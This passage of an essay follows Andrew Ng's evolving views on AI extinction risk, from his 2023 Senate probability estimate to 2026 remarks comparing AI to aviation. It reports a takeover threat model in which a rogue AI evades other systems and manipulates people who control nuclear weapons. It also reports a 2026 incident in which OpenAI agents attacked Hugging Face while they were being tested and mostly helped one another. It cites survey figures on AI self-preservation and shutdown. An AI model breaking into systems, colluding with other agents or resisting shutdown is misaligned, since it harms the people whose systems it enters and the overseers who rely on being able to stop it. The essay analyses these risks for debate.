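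### Ng asks how it would happen

Eight years later, Ng reopened the question. On 30 May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning. A week later, Ng (2023) wrote in *Existential Risk?*, published in his newsletter The Batch, that he respected both men but did not understand how AI could lead to human extinction. The fears reminded him of those Musk, Gates and Hawking had expressed a decade before, except that prominent scientists now shared them. He felt an ethical duty to keep an open mind, asked readers whom he should talk to, and promised to report back.

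So the thing that moved Ng to look again was the opinion of colleagues he admired. He mentioned no asteroid and no aliens.

Hinton was one of the people Ng talked to. According to Analytics India Magazine, the two discussed the need for AI researchers to reach a consensus, as climate scientists have on climate change. Ng also said they both thought current AI models understand the world. This was a shift from 2015, when he had pointed to clumsy translation programs as a sign of how differently machines learn from humans.

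In The Batch's Halloween issue, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, Ng reported the concerns of people he had consulted. They worried that somebody might use AI to build a biological weapon, or that AI might inadvertently wipe out humanity, as humans have wiped out other species without noticing. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to saying "it could happen". He wrote that he could no more disprove them than prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead space aliens to find and destroy us.

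Russell and Ng had now both used aliens. In Russell's story, the aliens have written to say when they will arrive, while in Ng's, nobody has any reason to think they exist. The image supports opposite conclusions because each man put his own estimate of the danger into it. Because nobody is building the aliens, Ng's version also leaves out the point Russell made with the airless migration, that people are working to create the thing that may endanger them.

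The complaint about vagueness is fairer than the comparison. Many warnings do go from a very capable machine to a dead planet without explaining how one leads to the other. But the Halloween letter does not discuss Russell's argument about the off switch, which does describe a mechanism. Russell did not give the sequence of events in the disaster, and Ng could reasonably have pressed him on that.

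### One chance in ten million

Ng then did something more useful than any of the analogies. In his statement to the Senate forum that December, Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, broke the disaster into steps and put a number on each. His example covers the next hundred years:

1. One of the world's leading AI systems adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity. He puts this at less than 1 in 1,000.
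2. The other leading systems fail to notice it and stop it, less than 1 in 100.
3. The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, for instance by manipulating people who control nuclear weapons, less than 1 in 100.

Multiplying the three gives one in ten million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, but said he believed the risk was "vanishingly small" whatever the exact figure.

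The multiplication is valid only if each number assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The second should be the chance that the other systems fail to stop a rogue one, given that a rogue one exists. If developers train their systems in similar ways, a flaw that corrupts one may corrupt the rest, and a system that can manipulate people into firing nuclear weapons can probably also evade the others. Keeping Ng's first number and raising the other two to 50% gives a one in 4,000 chance of extinction by this route, which is one of several.

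Ng defended his first number by saying that today's systems are smart enough to know people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. If someone asks such a system to cut carbon emissions, it knows they don't mean killing everyone, but it may not act on that knowledge.

The most-cited authors surveyed by Müller and Bostrom gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%, which is 800,000 times Ng's figure. They were answering a different question, about the long-run effect of AI as capable as a typical professional, but no difference in wording can account for much of a gap that size. Because the steps behind Ng's figure are written down, critics can at least point to the number they reject, which they can't do with the Mars analogy.

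The calculation also shows that Ng no longer relied on the danger being far off. He allowed a century and assumed that leading systems would be powerful. He estimated a tiny risk because he thought that such systems would rarely go wrong and that others would stop the ones that did.

In the Senate, Ng recommended something he had not in 2015, that Congress fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop realistic disaster scenarios, including catastrophic ones, and estimate the odds of each. This is close to what Alexander had claimed sceptics wanted all along, though Ng hoped the work would mostly weed out unrealistic worries. Also new was his argument that before AI helps a terrorist create a biological weapon, it will probably help drug companies produce many new cures quickly and cheaply. He offered this as a warning sign but named none for superintelligence.

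### Who gains from fear?

In the Senate statement, Ng also questioned the motives behind some of the warnings. He said large companies exaggerate the danger so that governments will pass rules, such as licensing, that "pull up the ladder" and protect them from competitors who give their software away. He added that non-profits raise money to fight "phantoms" and that individuals earn speaking fees, but he granted that some of the people who worry are sincere. He had been making the charge in interviews since October, when SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) noted that he had once taught machine learning to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and one of the signatories. Hinton replied publicly that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger, which does not fit well with the idea of a corporate plot.

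A company can profit from a true warning, though legislators should know that companies lobby for rules that suit them. Ng also has interests. He runs a fund that starts AI companies, and his evidence that fear was harming the young came from school students on courses designed by one of those companies. In 2015, in the comments under his essay, Alexander noted that people who dismiss worried AI researchers as biased and worried outsiders as ignorant never have to trust anyone who is worried. A reader replied that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is possible, and the only way to find out is to examine their arguments.

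Ng has continued to make this charge. His letter in The Batch, *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), traces warnings of an AI takeover to science fiction and accuses some entrepreneurs of using the supposed dangers of their products to interest investors. A blog reposted the letter in December 2025, but it probably dates from 2024 because it refers to "last year's Halloween edition".

Ng returned to the subject in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told Bloomberg TV the industry was again stoking fear to gain publicity and shape regulation. The Next Web, which published the article, had looked into the wave of resignation posts that followed Coxon's and found imitation rather than coordination. Constantin also says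 that Europe "settled the argument in law", because the EU's AI Act lists loss of control among the risks of large models. Legislators can require companies to assess that risk, but listing it doesn't settle whether it is real.

### From Mars to aeroplanes

Ng's statements from 2023 don't mention Mars, and the press accounts of his 2026 remarks don't quote him using the analogy again. He may have kept using it in talks, but his argument has changed either way.

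At a summit in New Delhi at the start of October 2026, Ng compared AI to aviation. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody can control aeroplanes perfectly, but that engineers made them safer by repeatedly finding and fixing problems. "We are now in the middle of that process with AI," he said. He also said that important engineering work remained. A few weeks earlier, he had called for better testing and safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*.

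In 2015 Ng compared AI risk to overpopulation on a planet nobody had reached, to argue that no one could usefully begin working on it. His later comparison is with an aeroplane, which is already in service and whose faults people can usefully look for. He has therefore given up the strongest premise of his original argument, at least for the faults of present systems, but he still disputes that those faults could lead to extinction. LeCun's turbojet analogy raised the same question of whether people will survive the early failures and learn from them.

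Ng applied the comparison to a real failure, the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. He said the attack amounted to "engineering problems to be solved". METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. Nobody died, and OpenAI tightened its security, so the episode fits the aviation pattern fairly well.

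Two of Ng's other comparisons fit badly with the incident in which AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. He had told the Senate that regulating large AI models makes as much sense as regulating high-horsepower motors, since a motor is harmless until somebody builds it into a product. But the agents were still being tested when they broke in. In New Delhi he said that when a person dents a wall with a hammer, nobody blames the hammer, and that companies should not get away with saying "my rogue AI did it". This is a sensible rule about liability, but it doesn't follow that AI behaves like a hammer. The law holds people responsible when their dogs bite, even though a dog can do things its owner never intended.

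The attack is also relevant to the second step in Ng's calculation, where other AI systems catch the rogue one. The agents in the attack mostly helped one another. This is only weak evidence against Ng's figure, because the agents all came from one company and he was counting on rival systems.

Ng has also changed his mind about job loss. For years he said that talk of killer robots distracted people from it, and in June 2023 he was still more worried about jobs than some of the optimists he cited. In New Delhi, he listed job loss alongside the end of the world as a fear that businesses promote for publicity. He now says the harms of worrying are burdensome regulation, damage to open-source software and students avoiding the field.

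### Tools and agents

Ng may have stopped arguing that the danger is too distant to worry about, but many of his colleagues still hold that view. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025; "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of catastrophe) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Of these, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists, is "too far away to be worth worrying about". This was the survey statement closest to Ng's Mars analogy.

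| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% |
| It is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% |
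| Existing methods can produce it | 27% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

In the first and fourth rows, 77% think researchers should be concerned and 42% think the danger is too far away to worry about, so at least 19% must have agreed with both. Perhaps they meant that specialists should attend to the danger and everyone else needn't, which is roughly the agreement Alexander thought he saw in 2015. Agreeing with a slogan about "worrying" doesn't show whether someone holds this view or wants no work done at all.

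Field found that the answers clustered into two outlooks. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think it would have no goals of its own, anyone could turn it off and the risks were overstated, and they wanted it sooner. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to try to preserve itself and gave more weight to catastrophe. Those who wanted such AI soon averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale of agreement that AIs can always be turned off, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted it.

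Ng's comparisons of AI to motors and a hammer place him in the first group, while Russell belongs in the second. This difference already existed in 2015, but the analogies people traded then mostly hid it, because neither an asteroid nor a crowded planet has purposes. Only the aliens want something, and the story leaves out what it is.

The less concerned respondents also knew less about safety research. Across the sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals will seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Russell's argument about the off switch relies on this idea. A third of respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem. Field suggests that explaining the basic concepts better would help.

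Ignorance may cause the lack of concern, but the survey can't show that it does. People who are already worried have more reason to read about alignment and learn its vocabulary. Ng talked to many prominent people who worry about AI risk and was not persuaded. The sample is also small. Only about 10% of the people Field wrote to responded, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme where he was working.

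### Do comparisons change anyone's mind?

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI law and governance, collected 55 analogies for AI in a 2023 review, *AI is Like…*, and considered what each suggests about policy. He argued that such comparisons affect which problems policymakers take up and which existing laws seem to apply, and that courts and legislators had already relied on them in regulating the internet. For example, a senator who accepts Ng's comparison of AI to a motor will regulate medical devices and leave large models alone. Maas warned against using analogies without examining what they imply, but he did not conclude that people should avoid them, which would hardly be possible.

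Experiments on ordinary readers are less conclusive. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read a short report that described crime in an invented city as either a beast or a virus. Readers of the "beast" version more often proposed catching and punishing criminals, while readers of the "virus" version leaned more towards social reform. Few thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the crime statistics in the report.

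Gerard Steen and two colleagues repeated the study in 2014, adding a version with no metaphor and asking for people's preferences before as well as after reading. They found no effect of the metaphor in four experiments. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied the next year that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first study, and reported that the effect returned when they updated the materials to allow for this. The effect is probably small if it depends on such adjustments.

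These readers saw a one-word metaphor, such as "beast" for crime, in a paragraph about a familiar problem. Ng's audiences heard a joke from a famous expert about a problem most of them had never considered. His analogy may therefore have influenced them more than "beast" influenced the readers, or his reputation may have persuaded them without it. None of the three studies tested an analogy like the ones about Mars or an asteroid.
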